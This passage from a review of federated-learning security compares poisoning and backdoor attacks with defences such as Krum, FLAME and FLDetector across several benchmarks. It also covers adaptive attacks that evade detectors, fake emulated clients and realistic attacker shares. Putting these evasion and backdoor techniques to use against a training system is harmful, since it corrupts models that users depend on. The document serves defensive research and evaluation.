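| Median | 42.4% | 54.5% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 9.0% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Bulyan | 27.8% | 11.3% | 56.4% | 63.0% |
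| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% | 92.0% | 72.0% |

FLAME keeps the largest group of updates that point in similar directions, shrinks the long ones and adds noise. FLTrust weights each update by how closely it matches one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset.

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan were the best defences against data poisoning on CIFAR-10. Against model poisoning on MNIST, all three did worse than no defence at all. FLTrust was the best defence against both kinds of poisoning on MNIST but let almost half of the data-poisoning attacks through on CIFAR-10. It also needs clean data at the server, which Dao and colleagues consider contrary to the purpose of federated learning.

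Each figure in the table is an average over four combinations of training method and data split. With uneven CIFAR-10 data and the shorter local training, Krum limited attack success to 9.4 percent. However, the model's ordinary accuracy was 44.6 percent, ten points lower than with plain averaging.

Zhang and colleagues also combine the two measures into one score for data poisoning, adding the fraction of normal accuracy that survives to the fraction of attacked inputs on which the attack fails. A perfect defence scores 2. Only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75, a score that could mean either full accuracy with a backdoor that works a quarter of the time or no backdoor but a quarter of the accuracy lost. On uneven data, the best defences scored about 1.6.

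### Backdoors when a tenth of clients are compromised

BackFed's tests involve fewer attackers. They make up 10 percent of all clients, and the server picks clients at random, so most CIFAR-10 rounds contain one attacker or none. The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The last column shows how much each rule reduces performance when nobody attacks.

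| Rule | Fixed pattern, CIFAR-10 | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | IBA, CIFAR-10 | Fixed pattern, FEMNIST | Edge-case, FEMNIST | Accuracy without attack, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 90.0% | 100% | 66.9% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 85.6% | 93.0% | 70.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 68.9% |
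| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 26.4% | 88.5% | 54.1% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 10.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 27.9% |

FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. The robust learning rate reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction.

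Krum was the only rule that stopped the fixed pattern on both datasets with a tolerable loss of accuracy, about seven points on FEMNIST. It failed completely against IBA and against the edge-case trigger on FEMNIST. The robust learning rate had the lowest attack success rates overall, but a model trained under it from scratch classified only 27.9 percent of characters correctly. That figure shows the accuracy an operator would get by using the rule from the start. It doesn't describe the attacked models, because the attack tests began with a model that plain averaging had already trained.

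The fixed pattern was more successful under the trimmed mean and the geometric median than under plain averaging, but it also faded sooner. On CIFAR-10 it lasted 263 rounds under averaging, 70 under the geometric median and 20 under the trimmed mean. A difference in the server learning rate would explain both results. For the rules that have a server learning rate, Dao and colleagues applied only a tenth of each combined update. If the other rules applied theirs in full, the model would learn and forget the backdoor faster under those rules, and part of the gap would have nothing to do with robustness.

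Changing the form of the attack reversed the ranking of the defences. When all the compromised clients attacked CIFAR-10 in a single round with scaled-up updates, the trimmed mean cut the success rate to 0.8 percent and norm bounding cut it to zero. With Krum, the best rule against the slow attack, the success rate reached 75.8 percent. The scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum scored them as the most typical. A paper that tested only one of these attacks could have recommended either Krum or the trimmed mean, depending on which attack it used.

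### Finding the attackers

Other defences try to identify bad updates and discard them before averaging. Of the six that Dao and colleagues tested, Multi-Krum was the best on CIFAR-10, removing 83 percent of the attackers' updates and lowering the fixed pattern's success rate to 12.2 percent. But the experimenters supplied it with the number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not know. Given the same information on FEMNIST, Multi-Krum removed only 26 percent of the attackers' updates, while DeepSight, which inspects the structure and outputs of each submitted model, removed 94 percent.

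A high detection rate doesn't guarantee a clean model. Multi-Krum removed 82 percent of IBA's updates on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded every time. The remaining updates may have been enough to plant the backdoor, or IBA's computed trigger may have worked partly as an adversarial example, which no filter on updates can prevent.

Detection also produces false alarms. In FEMNIST rounds that contained no attacker, FLAME discarded 39 percent of the updates and DeepSight 26 percent. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a test task in the shared model to expose backdoored clients, discarded 99 percent. Accuracy was 72.6 percent with FLAME and 73.7 percent with DeepSight, compared with 74.8 percent with plain averaging. The average loss was small, but it could be large for writers with unusual handwriting if the filter regularly discards their updates.

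Defences differ far more in computing time than in accuracy. In FLPoison, Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging, and DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long.

### One defence, three verdicts

FLAME was among the best defences in FLPoison. It also did well in a 2026 comparison by Bouchiha and colleagues, who ran the same attack with and without a central server, with 15 percent of clients compromised. With a server, FLAME and Multi-Krum kept attack success at about 16 to 21 percent and left no lasting backdoor. Norm bounding and DeepSight did not prevent lasting backdoors, with success rates of up to 84 percent, although ordinary accuracy stayed above 94 percent throughout.

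In BackFed, FLAME removed only 11.5 percent of the attackers' updates on CIFAR-10, and the fixed pattern succeeded 84.2 percent of the time, more often than with no defence.

How often attackers take part may partly explain this. FLPoison has several attackers in every round, and their similar updates can form a group that FLAME separates from the honest majority. In BackFed, one attacker usually trains alongside nine honest clients, whose updates already differ from one another because their data is uneven. If this explanation is right, FLAME handles the larger attacker share more easily. The benchmarks also differ in their attacks and training settings, so only an experiment that varied one factor at a time could confirm this.

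When federated learning runs without a server, each client sees only its neighbours' updates. Bouchiha and colleagues' main conclusion is that both adapted defences and those designed for this setting fail with as few as 15 percent of clients compromised, especially when data are uneven.

### What defence papers usually test

Most published claims are based on much narrower tests than these benchmarks. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers from leading venues and counted how often each testing choice appeared.

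| Choice | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST as the only dataset | About 30% |
| IID data | About 50% |
| Simple attacks, such as label flipping or random noise | About 40% |
| Cross-device setting | 24% |

They then re-tested three defences under harder conditions. The first, the trimmed mean, lost almost no accuracy on MNIST but 50 percent on CIFAR-10 when 20 percent of clients were compromised.

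The second, FedRecover, tries to repair a poisoned model after training. It uses stored updates to estimate what the honest clients would have sent, and asks them for real updates only occasionally. On MNIST it restored accuracy from 80 to 91 percent, one point below the original. On CIFAR-10 it ended 19 points below. Khan and colleagues compared it with retraining from scratch with the honest clients. For the same amount of communication, FedRecover reached about 76 percent accuracy and retraining about 80. Comparing FedRecover only with the undefended model would not have revealed this, because it does improve on the poisoned model.

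The third, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. It made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, even after Khan and colleagues added noise to the images or labels. On FEMNIST, where handwriting differs naturally between writers, it missed every attacker.

The re-tests are poor evidence about flipped labels or backdoors because they use untargeted model poisoning, usually by attackers who know the server's rule and every honest update. In the 2019 experiments described earlier, flipped labels did far less damage than crafted updates. A defence tested only against label flipping may be adequate for clients whose software the attacker can't tamper with, but such a test doesn't justify its designers' claiming that it stops poisoning in general.

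A simple attack can do a lot of damage on average even if some defences handle it well. In FLPoison, random noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71.2 to 50.3 percent when averaged over the defences, slightly more than the crafted updates from the 2019 study did. But Zhang and colleagues add that rules based on robust statistics, such as Krum and the median, cope well with noise. The average drop is large mainly because of defences that lack such protection. Someone designing a defence needs to know which attack is worst for it, and an average over 17 others doesn't show that.

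A test can also be too easy because the attack would have failed without any defence. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round and plain averaging. The attack did serious damage when 20 percent of users were compromised, little or none below 5 percent, and none below 2 percent. Even a defence that did nothing would appear to work perfectly if tested on this task with 1 percent of users compromised.

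### Attackers who know the defence

Success against older attacks shows only that a defence handles attacks designed without it in mind. The defence's designer could study those attacks while developing it, but a real attacker can study the defence before attacking.

Khan and colleagues tested this by designing an attack specifically against FLDetector. The table shows the outcome with 20 percent of clients compromised.

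| Dataset | Attackers missed, one correction per round | Honest clients removed, one correction per round | Attackers missed, several corrections | Honest clients removed, several corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On MNIST, FLDetector caught every attacker before the attack was adapted and none afterwards. With one correction per round, the server also removed almost half of the honest clients. Across attacker shares from 5 to 20 percent, at least some attackers escaped in 30 of the 32 combinations tested. The FEMNIST row adds little, since FLDetector had missed every attacker there even before the attack was adapted.

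These are detection rates, and an attacker who has to avoid detection may also have to do less harm. Zhang and colleagues say that, in general, trying too hard to get past a defence can weaken an attack. Khan and colleagues measured one consequence of poor detection for FedRecover, which relies on a detector to exclude attackers before it repairs the model. When they set the detector to miss 30 percent of attackers and remove 30 percent of honest clients, the repaired FEMNIST model reached 67 percent accuracy instead of the original 82 percent.

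*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for several newer defences. Attacks tailored to FLAME and to centred clipping, with and without bucketing, broke those defences. A general attack that didn't require knowing which rule the server used broke FLDetector. An earlier strong attack had failed completely against FLAME and FLDetector, so testing only that attack would have made both defences look successful.

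Dao and colleagues assume that attackers don't know the server's rule, and FLPoison mostly uses general-purpose attacks. A defence that fails in either benchmark therefore has a real weakness, but an attacker who adapts might still beat one that succeeds.

### Why researchers still need standard attacks

The usual argument for standard attacks is that results can't be compared unless every defence faces the same one, which is why Dao and colleagues built BackFed. Adaptive attacks are tailored to each defence, which makes comparison harder. Their strength also depends on the skill and effort put into them, so if the designer of a defence also designs the attack on it, a half-hearted attack will make the defence look strong.

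The case for standardisation is sound. A fixed set of attacks can show that one defence is better than another against those attacks, and shared code makes errors easier to find. But a fixed set can't show that either defence is safe. Khan and colleagues ask for tests against the strongest existing attacks and against one tailored to the defence, which is compatible with standardisation.

Researchers have misread one of the most popular standard attacks, the distributed backdoor, which many defence papers now include. The original study reported that splitting the trigger among several clients beat a single attacker who used the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, point out that this comparison changed two things at once, because the split version also had more attackers. None of the 19 attack studies they reviewed had compared a split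 trigger with the same number of attackers using the whole trigger.

These results come from 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 points on average, depending on the set-up. With the same attackers and equal tuning, splitting the trigger changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. The split-trigger attack therefore owes most of its reputation to using more attackers. Splitting helped when the pieces were in the corners of the image instead of close together.

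In the same experiments, when a model was trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece typically worked 86 percent as often as the full trigger, compared with 19 percent when the model was trained on the full trigger. If the full trigger succeeds 90 percent of the time, for example, a piece that works 86 percent as often would succeed about 77 percent of the time. Yet of 15 papers that used the distributed backdoor as a baseline, none checked whether single pieces still worked, so a defence could pass by suppressing the full trigger even if its pieces remained usable.

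Lian and colleagues found no such failure in Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it. It suppressed the pieces as well as the complete trigger. But when the pieces had been in the corners, the remaining backdoor's success rate was 23 points higher than that of a backdoor inserted with the complete trigger. The rules that filter updates before averaging treated both versions alike, so testing only those rules would not have revealed the difference.

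## What share of clients could an attacker control in a real deployment?

Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker who wanted to control a quarter of its clients would need 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues use this example to argue that most poisoning research assumes an unrealistic attacker. They put the plausible share at up to about 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, or a million and 100,000 of the keyboard's installations. A test with 20 percent of clients compromised uses 200 times the first share and 2,000 times the second.

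### What it costs to control phones

To write updates directly, an attacker has to break into each phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe several ways to do this on a large scale: buying phones for about $25 each and removing their protections, renting access to phones that someone else has infected, or taking over a popular app or software component. At $25 each, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million and 250 million would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker then has to hide the phones from anti-malware and anti-abuse services, and may need to pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes.

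Someone with that many infected phones also has easier ways to profit from them, such as stealing logins, bank fraud or ransomware. This is a good argument that criminals who want money are unlikely to poison the model, but it is weaker for an attacker who wants to change what the model does on other people's phones, because those crimes don't achieve that.

Data poisoning has the higher ceiling because it doesn't require breaking into devices. Both ceilings are expert estimates, which Shejwalkar and colleagues drew from surveys of the field and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop, not from counts of infected phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew how such systems operate, but their employer had an interest in the answer.

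The paper applies the same limits on the attacker's share to systems with anywhere from a few thousand clients to ten billion. But an attacker has to pay for each phone, so the same share costs far less in a small system.

| System | 0.01% of clients | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion phones | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 200 million |
| 1 million phones | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
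| 10,000 phones | 1 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |

If an app has 10,000 honest users, an attacker who adds 2,500 phones controls 20 percent of all clients. At $25 each, those phones cost $62,500. The two ceilings therefore make the most sense for very large apps.

### How much damage do such small shares do?

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that cause general damage in much larger simulations than earlier studies, which typically had 50 to 100 clients and used all of them in every round. For FEMNIST, they split the data of each of 3,400 writers into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. The table shows the accuracy figures from the paper's introduction, all for plain averaging.

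| Dataset | Clients | Picked per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |

The FEMNIST row conflicts with the paper's results section. In that section, data poisoning lowers accuracy by about 5 points instead of 2, and model poisoning by about 2 instead of 10, from a starting accuracy of 82.3 percent. Swapping the two attacks would not make the figures match, and another version of the paper contains the same conflict. The difference matters because a loss of 10 points is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that plain averaging is "highly robust", as is the loss of 9 points on shopping records. The model-poisoning figure for CIFAR-10 is also hard to interpret, since 0.01 percent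 of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

Much of the protection comes from the server picking clients at random. In the FEMNIST simulation, an attacker share of 0.01 percent is three or four clients, and the server would pick one of them in about one round in 200. At 0.1 percent, about one round in 20 would include an attacker. If someone controls a fixed number of phones, each additional honest client makes those phones less likely to be picked.

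But Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that under plain averaging, a single selected attacker can stop the model from learning anything further by sending one enlarged update. If 0.01 percent of FEMNIST clients are compromised, the server has about a 92 percent chance of picking at least one attacker over 500 rounds.

The reported losses are nevertheless modest, partly because the researchers compared the highest accuracy the model reached during training with and without an attack. The first attacker would appear after about 200 rounds on average, when the model might already be close to its best. An attack that ruined the model from then on would hardly change its highest accuracy. An operator would lose little by testing every version and keeping a good one, but automatically releasing the last version could leave them with a useless model.

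Larger rounds also weaken the protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 25 to 50 clients per round, while real systems may use up to 5,000. The table shows how often a round drawn from a very large population would include at least one attacker.

| Compromised share | 50 clients per round | 1,000 clients per round | 5,000 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
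| 1% | 39% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If an attacker controlled just 0.01 percent of clients and each round sampled 5,000, about two rounds in five would include a compromised client. If one enlarged update can stop training, plain averaging would fail almost immediately. The simulations therefore don't show that plain averaging is safe in the largest deployments.

The evidence for simple defences is much stronger. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks at the plausible shares lowered accuracy by at most about one point on each of the three datasets. Even when attackers controlled 1 percent of clients, accuracy usually fell by less than one point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients poisoning the model, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points with norm bounding.

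Norm bounding also takes little computation. Its computing time grows in proportion to model size and the number of clients, as with plain averaging, while Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that large systems don't need elaborate rules to withstand general damage. However, in a survey by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, only two of nine industrial platforms listed any robust aggregation rule.

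Limiting how many examples each client may use is another low-overhead defence against data poisoning. In the main tests, each compromised client had 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while an average honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the honest average a realistic maximum. Within that limit, attacks by up to 1 percent of clients had a negligible effect on both datasets. The app can enforce the limit because a data-poisoning attacker doesn't control the app's software.

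### Backdoors need fewer clients

These results concern attacks meant to make the model worse on all inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their experiments. They acknowledge in an appendix that simple data poisoning can insert a backdoor even when the server uses strong defences.

A backdoor can succeed at shares they consider plausible. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model replacement needed only 0.01 percent of participants, equal to their ceiling for model poisoning. Data poisoning needed at least 0.5 percent, above its ceiling of 0.1 percent. Norm bounding would remove much of model replacement's advantage over data poisoning.

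In *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, Shejwalkar (2023) tested backdoor attacks without scaling, dividing CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and training for 1,000 rounds. The table compares plain averaging with federated rank learning, a defence in which clients send only a ranking of the model's parameters and the server combines the rankings by majority vote.

| Trigger | Averaging, 2% compromised | Rank learning, 2% | Averaging, 10% compromised | Rank learning, 10% |
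|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural feature | 82.7% | 49.2% | 95.7% | 91.2% |
| Edge-case | 77.3% | 64.6% | 94.0% | 90.3% |

With 2 percent of clients compromised, ordinary accuracy stayed at about 84 percent under both methods. Rank learning helped at 2 percent but hardly at all at 10 percent. These shares are 20 and 100 times the 0.1 percent ceiling for data poisoning, so we can't tell from these results how a backdoor would perform at that ceiling.

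Shejwalkar also states that a pixel-pattern backdoor would have zero success without scaling. Dao and colleagues reached 58 percent success on the same dataset with unscaled updates and 10 percent of clients compromised. The difference may be due to the amount of poisoned data, since their attackers poisoned about a third of every batch, while Shejwalkar's used 256 poisoned images in total.

### Which backdoors survive realistic conditions?

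Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested backdoors with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 percent of clients compromised, a range they call practical. Even 1 percent is ten times the data-poisoning ceiling of Shejwalkar and colleagues and 100 times their model-poisoning ceiling. In a deployment of a billion phones, the range would require 10 million to 100 million compromised devices. Chen and colleagues cite the same argument about cost, but they take their range from two earlier attack papers and don't estimate what an attacker could afford.

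Their realistic setting had the uneven data, slow devices and failed uploads described earlier, and the server picked ten of 100 clients at random in each round. The server used plain averaging with no defence, and under the threat model, attackers could not scale their updates. The researchers measured attack success and its variation over the last tenth of training, which was 200 rounds for images and 50 for text and tabular data. They plotted the results without listing exact values, so the comparison here is qualitative.

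The edge-case attack worked best on Texas100, a set of hospital records, where it remained effective at every attacker share and reduced ordinary accuracy comparatively little. The strongest attacks on film reviews and news articles also had high success rates and reduced accuracy only slightly.

On the hospital records, the distributed trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin attacks succeeded much less often than the edge-case attack at every attacker share. Model replacement was also largely ineffective on the shopping records.

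Success also varied widely from round to round for some otherwise successful attacks on both image datasets and both sets of records. More attackers didn't always produce a stronger backdoor. Chance may explain part of this, because at 1 percent only one client is compromised, and the server picks it in about five of the last 50 rounds of a text experiment.

The failure of model replacement is less informative than it looks, because without scaling the attack is little more than ordinary poisoned training. If the server doesn't check update size, an attacker has no reason to give up scaling unless the loss of accuracy would expose the attack.

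Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks in their realistic setting partly to random participation and small attacker shares. But their ideal setting appears to differ from the realistic one only in the clients' data, devices and connections. If attackers took part equally often in both settings, participation can't explain the difference in attack strength.

### Fake clients

An attacker may not need to infect real phones to control many clients. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, assume that one laptop can run software that imitates many Android phones and registers them as clients. Their attack, PoisonedFL, aims to reduce the shared model's overall accuracy. The attacker sees the shared model whenever the server selects a fake client, but knows nothing about honest clients' data or updates, or about the server's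 defence.

The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The fake clients equaled 20 percent of the genuine ones, or 16.7 percent of all 1,440 clients. The server picked a tenth of all clients in each round, so on average 24 of the 144 it picked were fake.

Earlier attacks of this kind often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, so much of their effect cancelled out. PoisonedFL keeps pushing the model in one random direction and adapts the size of its updates to the server's response. The table compares the model's error rates on CIFAR-10 under PoisonedFL and MPAF, an earlier attack that also uses fake clients. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90 percent.

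| Server's method | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Norm bounding | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 34.8% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 37.0% | 80.1% |

Some of these defences relied on information that a real server would lack. According to the supplement to the 2025 version, the trimmed mean was given the number of fake clients, and norm bounding set its limit from the average size of genuine updates. PoisonedFL's effect also varied by dataset. On shopping records, it raised the error rate under FLAME only from 12 to 28 percent.

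On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5 percent of the genuine ones broke every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, the proportion of clients the server picked per round made almost no difference. Random selection therefore gives little protection once attackers are common enough to be picked regularly.

The two studies tested different attacker shares, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that norm bounding is sufficient. Xie and colleagues went no lower than 1 percent, while Shejwalkar and colleagues based their main conclusion on 0.1 percent or less. Xie and colleagues also trained for longer, so a consistent push in one direction had far more time to build up. Their runs lasted 6,000 to 10,000 rounds, compared with 500 to 1,000 in the main tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a 5,000-round test, but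 it used other attacks, so it doesn't show how well norm bounding would work against PoisonedFL at 0.1 percent.

The main disagreement is over whether fake clients could get in. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep them out, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before it uses federated learning. The same passage cites a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows how easily attackers can create accounts. But a fake account doesn't have to pass as a genuine phone, whereas a fake client may have to, because Android lets apps check the device they run on.

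Xie and colleagues cite existing emulators as evidence that their threat is practical, but don't measure how many emulated phones would pass such a check. That number probably varies by operator. To match the attacker share in their main experiment, an attacker would need 200 million fake clients on an app with a billion users, but only 240 on an app with 1,200 users and weak registration checks.

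### Hospitals, banks and insiders

In a project with ten hospitals, one dishonest member makes up 10 percent of the clients, and two make up 20 percent. A ceiling of 0.1 percent is meaningless there, because even one attacker is a share that would count as high in any phone experiment.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is nevertheless unlikely in such projects. Contracts bind the members, and professionals maintain their software. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital and keep control throughout training. Members that colluded would breach their contracts, and a member that hacked another would risk prosecution. They add that large data thefts don't refute this, because the thieves took information quickly and didn't alter the systems.

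The supplement to the PoisonedFL paper also describes model poisoning as more feasible in systems made up of phones and similar devices. The two research groups therefore agree about which kind of system is easier to attack, though they disagree about how many clients an attacker could control.

For data poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that each train on data from many users. A small share of users supplied false data, up to 100 times as much as an average user. Honest data still far outweighed the false data, so the effect was negligible even under plain averaging, whether the researchers spread these users evenly or concentrated them in a few organisations.

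That experiment covers dishonest customers of a large consortium, but not a case where two of ten members are dishonest. The ten-hospital simulation by Kalapaaking and colleagues covers that case, but they left out details needed to judge how strong the attack was.

Contracts also don't prevent mistakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a server checking for bad updates can't distinguish a deliberate attack from a malfunction. If a hospital's software swaps two diagnosis codes when it exports records, its updates will resemble those of a label-flipping attacker. Two hospitals with the same faulty software would make up 20 percent of a ten-member project. It is therefore reasonable to test small consortia with high shares of flipped labels, even if deliberate model poisoning is rare.

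An insider might also control a high share of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that someone inside the company behind an app might reach a double-digit percentage of its clients, but they argue that such a person could probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help. This argument is less convincing for a consortium, because an employee of one hospital may be able to change its records or training software without access to the server, which another organisation may run.

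### Testing a guarantee

A high attacker share can be useful in a test even if no real attacker could reach it. Shejwalkar explains in his dissertation that his earlier attacks assumed up to 25 percent malicious clients because most robust rules were claimed to withstand that many. If such a rule fails at 20 percent, its guarantee rests on assumptions that didn't hold in the test, so the claim was too broad. But the failure doesn't measure the risk to an app where attackers control one client in 10,000.

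A defence that passes a test with 20 percent attackers may still perform badly at lower shares. FLAME did well in a benchmark with several attackers in every round and badly in another where most rounds had one attacker or none. An operator of a large app needs tests with rare attackers and long training runs, while a ten-member consortium needs tests in which one, two or three members send bad updates every round.

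### Are there any recorded attacks?

Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe a documented poisoning attack on a deployed federated-learning system. Both papers rely on simulations and on arguments about what attackers could afford. Chen and colleagues tested simulated clients, although their title refers to security risks "in the wild".

Real attacks may have happened even though these papers report none, since an operator may not notice a backdoor or a small loss of accuracy. The plausible ranges are therefore estimates that no one can check against a record of real attacks.
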